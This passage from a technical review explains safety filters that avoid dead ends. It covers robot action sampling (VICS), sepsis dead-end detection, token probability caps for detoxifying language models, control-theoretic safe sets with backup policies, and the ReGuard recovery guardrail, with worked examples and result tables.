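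Their standard of success is safe completion, which means the robot finishes its task and keeps its safety cost within a limit. A robot that stops at the first difficulty doesn't count as a success, even if it causes no harm.

#### Feasible-future mass

The ideal distribution over complete runs keeps those that end in safe completion and discards the rest. If we work back from it to the next action, each action's probability is proportional to

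π(a) · exp(β · R(a) − λ · C(a)) · Z(a)

π(a) is the model's own probability for the action. R(a) and C(a) are its immediate reward and cost, and β and λ determine how much they matter. Z(a) is the feasible-future mass. It is an average over everything that may happen after the action, in which runs without safe completion count as zero and the others have a weight that depends on their later rewards and costs. (This Z is different from the accepted mass.)

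If β and λ are zero, Z(a) is the probability of safe completion after the action, which is the action's value. The formula then multiplies the model's probability by this value, the same rule that gives the closest safe model for text.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the formula with four actions:

| Action | Model's probability | Passes a local safety check | Feasible-future mass | Ideal probability |
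|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Safe-looking move with no way out | 8/27 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Move that may work | 2/27 | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Move that will work | 1/27 | yes | 1 | 2/3 |

The model assigns the highest probability to the unsafe shortcut. A filter that checks only the next movement removes the shortcut, but the move with no way out then has 8/11 of the remaining probability. A filter that also removed actions with no chance of safe completion would make the third action the most likely. Finding the best action requires comparing how large these chances are.

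Multiplying by the value at every token makes every text response safe, but the same method doesn't make every robot run safe. If the 1/4 in the table reflects chance in the environment, a program that drew actions from the last column would complete the task safely 75% of the time (1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1). The ideal distribution over runs also excludes runs that fail by chance, but a real program can choose only the actions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore present the ideal distribution as a reference and don't claim that their program achieves it.

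A mass of zero means only that *this model* will never complete the task safely after the action. Another controller might be able to.

#### Why a local check can't find the difference

Nguyen and colleagues call the move with no way out a "safe dead end". In this report's terms, it leads to an unrecoverable state, at least for the model in question.

Their Proposition 2 concerns two actions with the same probability under the model and the same immediate reward and cost. Safe completion is possible after the first action but not after the second. Any rule that uses only these local quantities must treat the two actions the same, whereas the ideal rule gives the second a probability of zero.

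The proof only constructs such a pair, but the point applies beyond badly tuned safety checks. Another of the paper's examples has two equally likely worlds. In the first, only the left action allows safe completion, and in the second, only the right one does. The local information is the same in both, so any rule based on it alone will succeed half the time on average, while a rule that takes into account what each action leads to will succeed every time.

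An exact value would supply this information, but good values are hard to get for a robot.

### The gate in VICS

Calculating the feasible-future mass would require simulating many possible futures before each movement. Nguyen and colleagues instead developed a faster approximation called VICS, for "viability-corrected sampling". The general version, VICS-G, works as follows:

1. The model draws an action.
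2. A gate checks the action for warning signs. It may repeat a movement that just failed or caused a collision, end the task too early, or break an explicit prohibition. If there are no such signs, the robot executes the action.
3. Otherwise, the program compares the action with the model's 12 most likely ones. It removes those that are much less likely than the model's favorite or that fail checks on safety and the task, then ranks the rest.
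4. If the best remaining action passes a final check, the robot executes it. If it fails the check, or no action remains, the robot executes the action that the model drew in the first place.

The gate saves time, but it can let through a move that looks safe and leads to a dead end. If such a move hasn't failed before and breaks no explicit rule, the program never compares it with the alternatives. The researchers measure the loss using the logarithm of the feasible-future mass. That mass is zero for a dead end, so its logarithm is minus infinity and the loss is infinite.

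The fallback is weaker than SQRL's. If no action passes the comparison, the robot carries out the action that triggered the alarm. At that step, this is no worse than using the model without a filter, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

Theorem 2 limits the loss only when the robot executes the action that the comparison chose. Any loss then comes from good actions missing from the list, good actions that the checks removed, or errors in the ranking. The theorem also requires that at least one action with a safe future remains in the comparison, and that the best such action outranks every action without a safe future. The result covers only a single decision. Nguyen and colleagues do not extend it to whole runs, because each action changes which states, candidates and errors come next.

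The score that ranks the actions doesn't estimate the feasible-future mass either. It adds the model's log-probability, a penalty for recent harm and failed attempts, and a "continuation" term, which gives a small bonus to turning or moving forward and penalizes actions the robot has recently repeated. The score can help a robot that keeps driving into the same obstacle, but it can't detect a trap the robot has never encountered.

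### How well VICS works

The researchers tested VICS-G in simulated homes on three types of task: picking up, finding, and fetching an object. For each type, they used one model trained only for the task and another that also had safety training. Each setting had 160 to 200 episodes. The safety cost is the simulator's penalty for events such as collisions.

| Task and model | Success without filter | Success with VICS-G | Cost without filter | Cost with VICS-G | Change in cost |
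|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, task training only | 89.4% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 1.63 | −1.9% |
| Pick up, safety training | 92.5% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.34 | −14.1% |
| Find, task training only | 78.0% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 3.39 | −57.5% |
| Find, safety training | 85.0% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.86 | −23.7% |
| Fetch, task training only | 48.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 10.78 | −28.4% |
| Fetch, safety training | 57.0% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 3.01 | −13.3% |

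The average cost fell in all six settings, and the success rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The RCD decoder, which applies the local penalties at every step, reduced costs by 36% to 88%. But its success rate was 3.5 to 20.3 points lower than without a filter, and its episodes were shorter, so part of its lower cost came from stopping early.

In one episode, which the researchers selected to show the difference, the robot had to find an apple. Without a filter, it kept retrying a blocked forward movement and failed with a cost of 23. With RCD, it gave up at a cost of 3. With VICS-G, it turned, backed away and reached the apple at a cost of 11.

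A second version, VICS-S, adds rules for each task, such as when the robot may release an object. Its largest gain in success was 3.5 points, on the fetching task with the model trained only for the task, where it also reduced the cost by 46%. On the same task with the safety-trained model, success rose 1.7 points, but the cost was 38% higher than without a filter.

The main results warrant some caution because the researchers chose the program's settings using about 10% of the episodes in each type of task and included those episodes in the reported results. They also present the six comparisons as descriptive, without statistical tests.

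#### Does looking ahead help?

It is less clear that the improvement comes from considering the future. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by switching off only the continuation term. With the term on, the average cost was lower in four of the six settings and higher in two, but the confidence intervals for all six differences included zero. In the finding task, with the model trained only for that task, the term reduced success by three points. Most of the benefit of VICS-G therefore probably comes from the gate and the penalties for harm and failed attempts.

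VICS-G reduced the cost more than a simpler rule that switches to another action after a failure. On the fetching task, with the safety-trained model and random changes to the size of the robot's movements, the simpler rule reduced the cost by 1.3%. VICS-G reduced it by 15.9% when the program was also given the result of the last movement, and by 6.8% when it was not. The difference between the two VICS-G figures could be due to chance.

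The last experiment comes closest to the theory. VICS-R, which extends VICS-G, simulates the future once, early in the episode. It runs four simulated continuations for each of up to three actions and chooses the action that most often leads to completion at zero cost. The test used 172 fetching tasks in a modified simulator.

| Method | Completed the task | Completed it at zero cost | Average cost |
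|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 57.0% | 28.5% | 4.05 |
| VICS-G | 58.7% | 27.9% | 3.23 |
| VICS-R | 58.7% | 30.2% | 3.12 |

VICS-G reduced the average cost by a fifth, but the robot completed no more tasks at zero cost than it did without a filter. As with the average rule for text, a lower average doesn't mean that more runs are free of harm. The robot completed 52 tasks at zero cost with VICS-R and 48 with VICS-G, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.34).

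Four continuations are also very few. If an action has a 30% chance of safe completion, all four will fail 24% of the time, and the action will look like a dead end. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for a number of continuations that is guaranteed to be enough. For three equally likely actions, one with a 60% chance of safe completion and two with a 30% chance, the formula requires about 1,050 continuations per action for the program to choose correctly 95% of the time. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, but a real robot would still need an accurate simulator to run them and would have to wait for the results before moving.

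## Medical dead-end discovery and probability caps on tokens

A robot that has slipped onto the ice will almost certainly fall whatever it does, and its filter leaves it no action to take. Intensive care researchers study the first problem by looking for conditions in which a patient will die regardless of treatment, and for the treatments that lead to those conditions.

They call such a condition a dead end. We keep that term for a state in which a filter leaves nothing to choose, and call theirs an unrecoverable state. Whether a state is unrecoverable depends only on the patient and the possible treatments, but whether it is a dead end also depends on the filter's threshold. If the values are exact and the threshold is above zero, every unrecoverable state is a dead end. But a dead end can be recoverable, as the choice between "The" and "A" was at a threshold of 0.5.

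The theory of dead ends began with programs that learn by trial and error. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) caps the probability of each exploratory action to keep such programs out of dead ends, states in which they have already lost but the game continues. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) adapts the theory to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because nobody may experiment on these patients, the program has to learn from old records.

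### Two value functions

In a rescue state, the opposite of an unrecoverable state, some way of choosing treatments guarantees recovery. Unlike an unrecoverable state, which no treatment can get a patient out of, a rescue state can be lost through a wrong treatment.

Fatemi and colleagues define two value functions, neither with a discount. For the first, Q_D, the reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. For the second, Q_R, it is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Both assume the best possible care after the current treatment, whereas a token's value assumes that the base model continues. For treatment a in state s,

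−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to an unrecoverable state, and F_D is the probability of immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient reaches a recoverable state but dies later despite the best care.

Suppose a treatment kills 10% of patients immediately and puts 20% in an unrecoverable state. The other 70% could still recover, but one in seven of them, or 10% of all patients, would die even with the best care. These losses total 40%, so Q_D is −0.4, and the patient's best achievable chance of recovery is 1 + Q_D, or 60%.

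If every hospital stay ends in death or recovery, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, because the plan with the lowest chance of death also has the highest chance of recovery. The second function is therefore redundant when the values are exact, but it is a useful check when two neural networks estimate the functions separately.

### A threshold that exists but is unknown

The first four parts of Theorem 1 assume exact values and a finite number of states and treatments:

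- **T1.** Q_D is −1 exactly when the treatment is certain to lead to immediate death or an unrecoverable state.
- **T2.** Q_R is 1 exactly when the treatment is certain to lead to immediate recovery or a rescue state.
- **T3.** There is a threshold δ_D between −1 and 0 that separates the treatments in T1 from all others, whatever the state.
- **T4.** There is a threshold δ_R between 0 and 1 that separates the treatments in T2 from all others.

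T1 holds because a treatment value of −1 means that even perfect care afterwards saves nobody, so every state the treatment can lead to must be death or unrecoverable.

For T3, we set aside all treatments with a value of −1. Only finitely many values remain, so there is a lowest one, and it is above −1. If the most dangerous remaining treatment has a minimum death risk of 95%, δ_D can be −0.95.

The published proof has a small error here. It takes the highest risk over all treatments in recoverable states, but a recoverable patient may have one treatment that is certain to be fatal. The highest risk is then 100%, which leaves no room for a threshold. Excluding the treatments described in T1 fixes the proof.

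The finite number of states matters more, because with infinitely many states the risks could be 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on without end, and no threshold could separate all of them from 100%. In the intensive-care study, a neural network describes each patient's state with 64 real numbers, so the existence of a threshold is an extra assumption.

Even where the threshold exists, the theorem gives no formula for it. The threshold depends on the true probability of every outcome of every treatment, which nobody knows, and estimated values also have errors. Fatemi and colleagues show such errors in LifeGate, a small grid world with an area where the agent drifts to its death whatever it does. Every square in that area has an exact value of −1. After incomplete training, a threshold of −0.7 identified most of these squares but missed some.

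### The security rule

If a treatment has probability d of leading to immediate death or an unrecoverable state, the security rule allows a policy to choose it with probability at most 1 − d. In the example above, d is 30%, so the cap is 70%. Since d is unknown, Fatemi and colleagues use 1 + Q_D as the cap, which is 60% in the example. By part T5 of the theorem, any policy that stays within this cap also satisfies the rule, because Q_D also includes later deaths.

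The theorem does not establish that such a policy exists. Each cap applies to one treatment, but the probabilities of all the treatments have to add up to one. If h(a) is the cap on treatment a, no policy can obey the caps unless

Σₐ h(a) ≥ 1

This condition is also sufficient. Dividing each cap by the sum of the caps gives probabilities that add up to one, and none exceeds its cap because the sum is at least one. For n treatments with caps of 1 − d, the average risk can therefore be at most 1 − 1/n.

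| Number of options | Risk of each | Cap on each | Sum of caps | Can a policy obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.8 | no |
| 3 | 60% | 0.40 | 1.2 | yes |
| 25 | 60% | 0.40 | 10 | yes |
| 25 | 96% | 0.04 | 1 | yes, just |
| 50,000 | 99% | 0.01 | 500 | yes |

The third option in the second row is no safer than the first two. A hospital could turn the first row into the second by listing one drug under two brand names. In the last row, a policy can obey every cap and still lead to disaster 99% of the time.

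The rule can force a worse choice. Suppose one treatment has a 20% risk and the only alternative has a 70% risk. A sensible doctor would always choose the first, but the rule caps its probability at 80%, so at least a fifth of patients would have to get the second. The average risk would rise from 20% to at least 30%. Such a cap makes more sense for the exploring programs in the 2019 paper, which have to try many actions anyway.

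The security rule does not guarantee a minimum level of safety when an action's outcome is random. It works better for text, because adding a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix. The token's risk of leading to an unrecoverable state is therefore either 0 or 1, and the cap on its probability is too. The exact rule removes only the tokens that make a safe ending impossible, so it prevents dead ends under the same conditions as a completability check for code.

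#### Caps from estimated values

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that an estimate of Q_D can replace the exact values under three conditions. The estimate must be −1 in unrecoverable states, no higher elsewhere than the value computed from the estimates one step later, and never positive. The true values of any policy, even a poor one, meet these conditions.

An estimate of −1 for every treatment in every state also meets them, but it forbids everything. A pessimistic estimate therefore keeps the rule safe but makes it harder to follow, while an optimistic one makes it easier to follow but less safe. If the estimates in unrecoverable states fall only to −0.8, a treatment that is certain to be fatal can have a cap of 20% instead of zero.

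### The intensive-care study

The data covered 19,611 sepsis patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, 1,881 of whom died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and recorded 44 variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure. They sorted treatments into 25 combinations of five intravenous fluid levels and five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for 2,660 survivors and 282 nonsurvivors outside the training data.

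A treatment got a red flag if its estimated Q_D was at most −0.25 and its estimated Q_R was at most 0.75. With exact values, both conditions would mean a death risk of at least 25% under the best later care, so a treatment could be flagged at a risk far below the certainty in the definition.

The researchers flagged a patient's state using the median estimate over the 25 treatments, because the highest estimate is often an error. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a flagged patient may still be recoverable. If 13 treatments were certain to be fatal and the other 12 would cure the patient, the median would be −1.

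| Hours before the record ends | State flagged, died | State flagged, survived | Treatment flagged, died | Treatment flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Few survivors had a red flag at any of these times. Four hours before the end, the red-flag rates correspond to roughly 60 patients who died and eight who survived. Nearly four in five of the patients who died still had no red flag at that point. Including the looser yellow flag, for an estimated risk of 15% to 25%, raises the share of patients flagged to about 40% of those who died and 2% of those who survived.

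Most nonsurvivors did not seem doomed on arrival, since 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours. The researchers also examined 151 patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. The estimated values began to drop four to eight hours before the flag, while doctors were sharply increasing fluids and vasopressors. The first flag was a useful warning, but 77 of these patients survived and 74 died, so about half could clearly still recover when it appeared.

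#### What old records can't show

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have pushed some patients into unrecoverable states, because the networks rated other treatments as safer. The records can't establish this, because doctors give more vasopressors to patients who are getting worse, so heavy treatment may be a sign of decline rather than its cause. The researchers point out that survivors and nonsurvivors had similar severity scores before the flag, but doctors may have seen differences that the 44 variables didn't capture.

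*medR* (2026) makes a related objection to learning from survival alone. A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so the outcome is a noisy measure of how good any one decision was. The two networks learned from outcomes of this kind.

Decisions to stop treatment cause another problem. The study places a patient's death at the last record, which may be hours or days before biological death and may be when the family asked for life support to end. If doctors and families usually stop treatment in a certain condition, the patients whose treatment is stopped all die, and a network will learn that the condition is hopeless. More treatment might have saved some of them, but the data contain no examples of this.

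The flag rates may also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values. They had no data from a second hospital and did not ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments. They warn against denying a patient treatment based on the flags alone.

#### Earlier warnings

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average outcome with the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. On 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, its warnings came roughly ten hours earlier on average than the original method's. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.66 to 0.79. This measures how well the flags separate the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

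Part of the earlier warning comes from greater caution, since the flags also appeared earlier for survivors, by a similar margin. If the outcome is either death or recovery and the risks are exact, the average over the worst tenth is the ordinary risk multiplied by ten, up to 100%. A 5% risk becomes 50%, and any risk of 10% or more becomes 100%. This can't rank patients better than the ordinary risk does, so the improvement must come from how the networks learn. One training change, a penalty for overestimating rarely used treatments, raised the original method's score to 0.77 by itself.

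These scores would be very strict if used as caps. If only two treatments were available, each with a 6% risk, each would have a cap of 0.4, and no policy could obey both because its probabilities must sum to 1. This does no harm as long as the scores are used only as warnings.

No one yet knows whether such warnings save lives. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Zhao recommends testing a system silently alongside normal care first, then in controlled trials as the risk permits.

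### Capping the probability of toxic text

In 2023, researchers applied the theory to language models in a method called rectification, which aimed to reduce rude and hateful text. They relaxed the definition of an unrecoverable state because toxicity is often debatable and depends on context. A "β-dead-end" is a prefix from which the probability of a toxic ending is at least β. Rectification caps a token's probability at 1 − β if the token leads to such a prefix.

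The exact theory assumes the best possible continuation. Among tens of thousands of tokens, some token nearly always looks harmless, so the estimated risk would be close to zero everywhere. The researchers therefore trained their network on the tokens that came next in the training text. The resulting cap is the chance that an ordinary continuation will end without toxicity, which is essentially the value that value filters use.

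In our running example, "Sure", "Well" and "No" have base-model probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which are also their caps. Only "Sure" exceeds its cap, so its probability must fall to 0.2. Rescaling the three probabilities after this change so that they add up to one would raise "Sure" to 0.33, above its cap again. Dividing the remaining 0.8 between "Well" and "No" in their original proportions gives them 0.6 and 0.2, which keeps all three tokens within their caps. At the last token, an unsafe ending has a cap of zero. So if the values are exact and the program can keep within the caps at every step, every finished response is safe.

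It can't always do so. "The" and "A" each have a value of 0.40, so their caps add up to only 0.8 and the program reaches a dead end. The caps of the exact theory would allow both tokens freely, because each has a safe second token after it. The dead end occurs because the program uses the ordinary continuation in place of the best one.

The researchers also added a threshold ε, which changes a cap of V to (V − ε) / (1 − ε) and removes tokens with a value below ε. They noted that too high a threshold could leave no tokens available. For the same reason, they used top-k sampling instead of nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen level, and that set is often just a few synonyms.

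#### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

In the main test, the researchers gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the beginnings of sentences from the web. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each one and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic according to Perspective API, an automated scoring tool.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.2% | 32.3% |
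| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Checking whole continuations | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Rectification (ε = 0.4) and checking | 4.6% | 0.6% |

The fourth method, which needs no value function, generates up to four whole continuations and keeps the first that a toxicity classifier accepts, or the least toxic if it rejects them all. On non-toxic prompts it did slightly better than rectification alone. The two methods together worked much better than either alone, which suggests that they catch different mistakes.

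A network trained on text from the larger GPT-2 XL also worked for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. On a set of especially difficult prompts, it cut the share of toxic responses from 53.8% to 4.9% at ε = 0.3. Human judges compared rectified GPT-2 XL text with the output of an earlier method on 150 prompts. They found the rectified text less toxic in 27% of cases and more toxic in 15%, with no clear difference in grammar or coherence.

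The learned caps were probably not accurate probabilities. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled ten continuations and kept only the most and the least toxic. If one continuation in ten was toxic, about a third of the training texts for that prompt would be. This makes the caps stricter than the theory requires, and the threshold ε tightens them further.

#### What followed

The models behind these results are now obsolete, and the scores are hard to compare with later ones because Perspective API changes over time. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) had to recompute older methods' results for this reason.

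Later work on toxicity has mostly used other methods. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) adjusts token probabilities using the model's own internal representations, without a separate reward model. *CausalDetox* (2026) changes selected attention heads, components that control which earlier words the model draws on. Stronger changes to Llama-3-8B reduced toxicity on one dataset from 0.26 to 0.10 but raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, from 13 to 78. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) alters the numerical form of the prompt and leaves the choice of tokens alone. The value filter of Einbinder and colleagues still looks ahead but replaces the caps with a hard threshold.

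*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) also searches for unrecoverable states, using a method from control theory. Its monitor flags a prefix when a harmful ending is inevitable without intervention, and can then stop the response. A flagged prefix may still be recoverable, because the program may be able to steer the model to a safe ending.

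## Control-theoretic filters that keep a backup available

Control engineers avoid dead ends by making sure a safe way out exists at every step. A robot may speed up or move closer to an obstacle only if it could still get out of danger afterwards. The check has to look past the next moment because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

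### Sets of states that a system never has to leave

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 meter per step, and it then moves that far. At speed v, the hardest possible braking takes it through speeds of v − 1, v − 2 and so on down to 0. It therefore needs

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1) / 2 meters

to stop. At a speed of 3, this is 3 meters. If the wall is only 2 meters away, the robot hasn't hit anything yet and can avoid hitting it at the next step, but it will hit the wall one step later.

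Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make this distinction in *The Safety Filter* with the example of a drone that has not collided with anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone meets the constraint of not colliding, but it is not in a safe state.

A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it forever, starting from any state in the set. If the set also contains no failures, it is a safe set. In the example, the states in which the robot has at least v(v − 1)/2 meters left form a safe set, because braking keeps the robot in the set. It is also the largest safe set, because the robot can't avoid the wall from any other state.

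A filter that allows only actions that stay inside a safe set never reaches a dead end, because by definition at least one such action exists. Suppose the robot is 3 meters from the wall at a speed of 3:

| New speed | Distance left after moving | Distance needed to stop | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | no |
| 4 | hits the wall | – | no |

Completability checks for code work in the same way, with valid endings in place of braking.

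When chance affects the outcome, the rule has to be stricter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. This filter would reject the delivery robot's shortcut, which passed a value threshold of 0.9, so the robot would never slip onto the ice. The drawback is that the filter blocks every action with even the smallest chance of leading out of the set.

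Oh and colleagues also prove that no policy based on the current state can be certain to stay safe for all time if it starts outside the largest safe set. Suppose some policy could. The states from which it is certain to stay safe would form a safe set, because if the policy could leave them, its safety would not have been certain. Combining this set with the largest safe set would give a larger safe set, which is a contradiction.

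The result covers only guaranteed safety. From a state outside the set, the chance of staying safe could still be 99%, and a value filter might reasonably accept that state.

A safe set is easy to find, but it may be too restrictive to be useful. A robot that stands still in an empty room will never collide with anything, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may be dissatisfied with it. Early self-driving cars had a milder form of this problem and would take the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a busy highway.

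Finding the largest set is harder. For problems with finitely many states, *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the failures. It marks an action as unsafe if any of its outcomes is unsafe, and a state as unsafe if all its actions are. It repeats this until nothing changes. The running time grows in proportion to the number of actions and outcomes, but there are usually so many unsafe states that the method is impractical. Schmalz and Jain therefore developed a faster method that starts with a given policy and repairs it where necessary.

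### The monitor, the backup and the rule for intervening

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter as having three parts. A monitor checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe, a backup policy supplies a safe alternative, and an intervention rule determines which of the two actions the system carries out.

A filter with a good backup policy doesn't need to calculate the largest safe set. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) require the backup to have a known set of final states, such as standing still, that it never leaves once it reaches them. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, reaches a final state within a fixed time and without a failure.

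The recoverable states form a controlled-invariant set because, after one step of the backup, the system can still follow the rest of the backup's route, and once it reaches the destination, the backup keeps it there.

The simplest filter of this kind is model predictive shielding. Before each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by the backup. If the simulation reaches a final state without a failure, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the next step of the backup. Every accepted action leads to a state from which the backup works, so an admissible action always remains. Falling back to the token with the highest estimated value does not guarantee this.

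The guarantee requires the robot to start in a recoverable state and the simulation to be correct. The final states must also be safe forever. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) states the same condition for predictive safety filters, which compute a new backup plan at each step instead of using a fixed policy. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) explains that if such a filter fails to find a new plan, the system can follow the previous one to the end. Zhang's stored completion for text works the same way.

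Oh and colleagues tested how much it matters to check the backup. They trained a simulated car on two driving tasks with two filters that shared the same learned backup policy. One filter used a learned estimate of safety. The other simulated up to 100 steps of the backup before each action and checked that the car came almost to a stop. The simulating filter had no safety violations in five training runs per task. The estimate-based filter had some, though fewer than the two methods without a filter. The car performed at least as well with either filter as without one. Because the car was simulated, the filter could presumably predict its movements exactly, which would be harder with a real car.

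Backup-based filters can be too cautious because they evaluate an action by what the backup could do next. Suppose the robot is 2 meters from the wall at a speed of 3, but is about to turn into a side corridor. It can't brake before the wall, so model predictive shielding would already have intervened, even if the turn was safe. Another filter, gatekeeper, also simulates what happens if the robot follows its own controller for longer before switching to the backup. If the robot can complete the turn and then brake in the side corridor, gatekeeper lets it continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never intervenes where model predictive shielding would not.

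### When a refusal can be the backup

For a chatbot, the obvious backup is a short refusal followed by the end-of-sequence token. The filter would allow a token only if the text so far, the new token and the refusal together made a safe response. It would allow the model to end the response only if the text was safe as it stood. If no token passed, the filter would write the refusal.

This filter can't reach a dead end, for the same reason the robot's filter can't, and every finished response is safe according to the program's judge. The filter needs only a reliable judge of finished responses and a refusal that is safe on its own, so it doesn't require any values.

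The backup can be any known safe ending, not just a refusal. A backup filter could allow "The" and "A", the openings that the value filter rejected at a threshold of 0.5, as long as it had the safe second token available as its backup.

A refusal works as a backup only if it fits in the remaining length, so the program may need to start it before the limit is near. The refusal must also make the response safe despite what the model has already written. An apology may not help after the model has given half the instructions for a weapon, so the judge must recognize harm in incomplete instructions.

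The end-of-sequence token alone is a weaker backup because it can cut off text that the response needs to be safe. For example, an answer about cleaning products may be safe only because its last sentence warns the reader not to mix them with bleach. Stopping before that warning would make the answer more dangerous.

Stopping also has to be safe in the world outside the text. Once a chatbot has finished its response, nothing further affects the score. Schmalz and Jain model such final states as leading only back to themselves, much as the proofs about value filters pad short responses with end-of-sequence tokens.

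For an agent, the end of the text can trigger an action. In the system by Pandya and colleagues, the car doesn't carry out a steering command until the model writes the end-of-sequence token.

### Training a guardrail to recover

ReGuard, a guardrail by Pandya and colleagues, replaces a dangerous action with one meant to lead back to safety. They object to refusal as the standard response to danger because, if a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to continue can cause the accident.

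It uses a different kind of value from the token filters. A margin function measures the distance to failure and is negative once a failure has occurred. The safety value is then

V(s) = max over policies of (min over future times of the margin)

A state's safety value is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does everything possible to avoid failure. If the margin is the distance to the wall, the robot's safety value is d − v(v − 1)/2, where d is its current distance and v is its speed. At a speed of 3, the value is 3 when the wall is 6 meters away and −1 when it is 2 meters away. A state is in the largest safe set exactly when its safety value is not negative.

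Unlike a token's value, the safety value assumes the best possible continuation and measures its worst moment.

All three parts of the filter come from the safety value. The monitor estimates what this value would be after the proposed action, the recovery policy picks the action with the highest estimate, and the rule replaces the proposed action if its estimate is not positive.

When outcomes are random, the published formula averages over the possible next states, so, like the earlier robot filters, it can fail to rule out an unrecoverable one. Using the worst possible next state instead of the average would prevent this. The choice between them makes no difference in the paper's main driving test, because the car's movements are not random.

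ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model. It learned by trial and error in simulators, from the actual consequences of its actions, such as collisions.

#### Driving

In the main test, a model read a text description of a track with two round obstacles and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car moved at a constant speed, so it could not stop. The table shows how often each system succeeded when it made every decision itself.

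| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models were prompted but not trained for the task, and both are now outdated, so the last two rows are weak evidence about current models. The third row is a fairer comparison because that model started from the same small Llama model as ReGuard.

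Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for other models and compared it with a guardrail that can only refuse. They based this guardrail on LlamaGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, and trained it to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. If it predicted a failure, the simulation stopped.

The refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation prevented the crash. The cars reached the goal no more often with it than without a filter. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model it filtered.

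The researchers also gave the refusing guardrail a recovery policy, so it could steer the car instead of stopping the simulation. One such policy reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove by itself, more often than ReGuard, but it hardly helped as a backup because the alarm came too late. Similarly, a monitor that looks one step ahead would not warn the robot at a speed of 3 until it was too close to the wall to stop. A good monitor and a good backup can therefore fail together if the monitor isn't designed to trigger while the backup can still work.

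#### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Doing nothing would not fix a cart that was over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while the small Llama model without the extra training succeeded with five. With so few carts, the difference could be due to chance.

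In the last test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's prompt included the correct direction, so the test mainly measured whether it could recognize danger and give convincing advice.

| Driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failure alone | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

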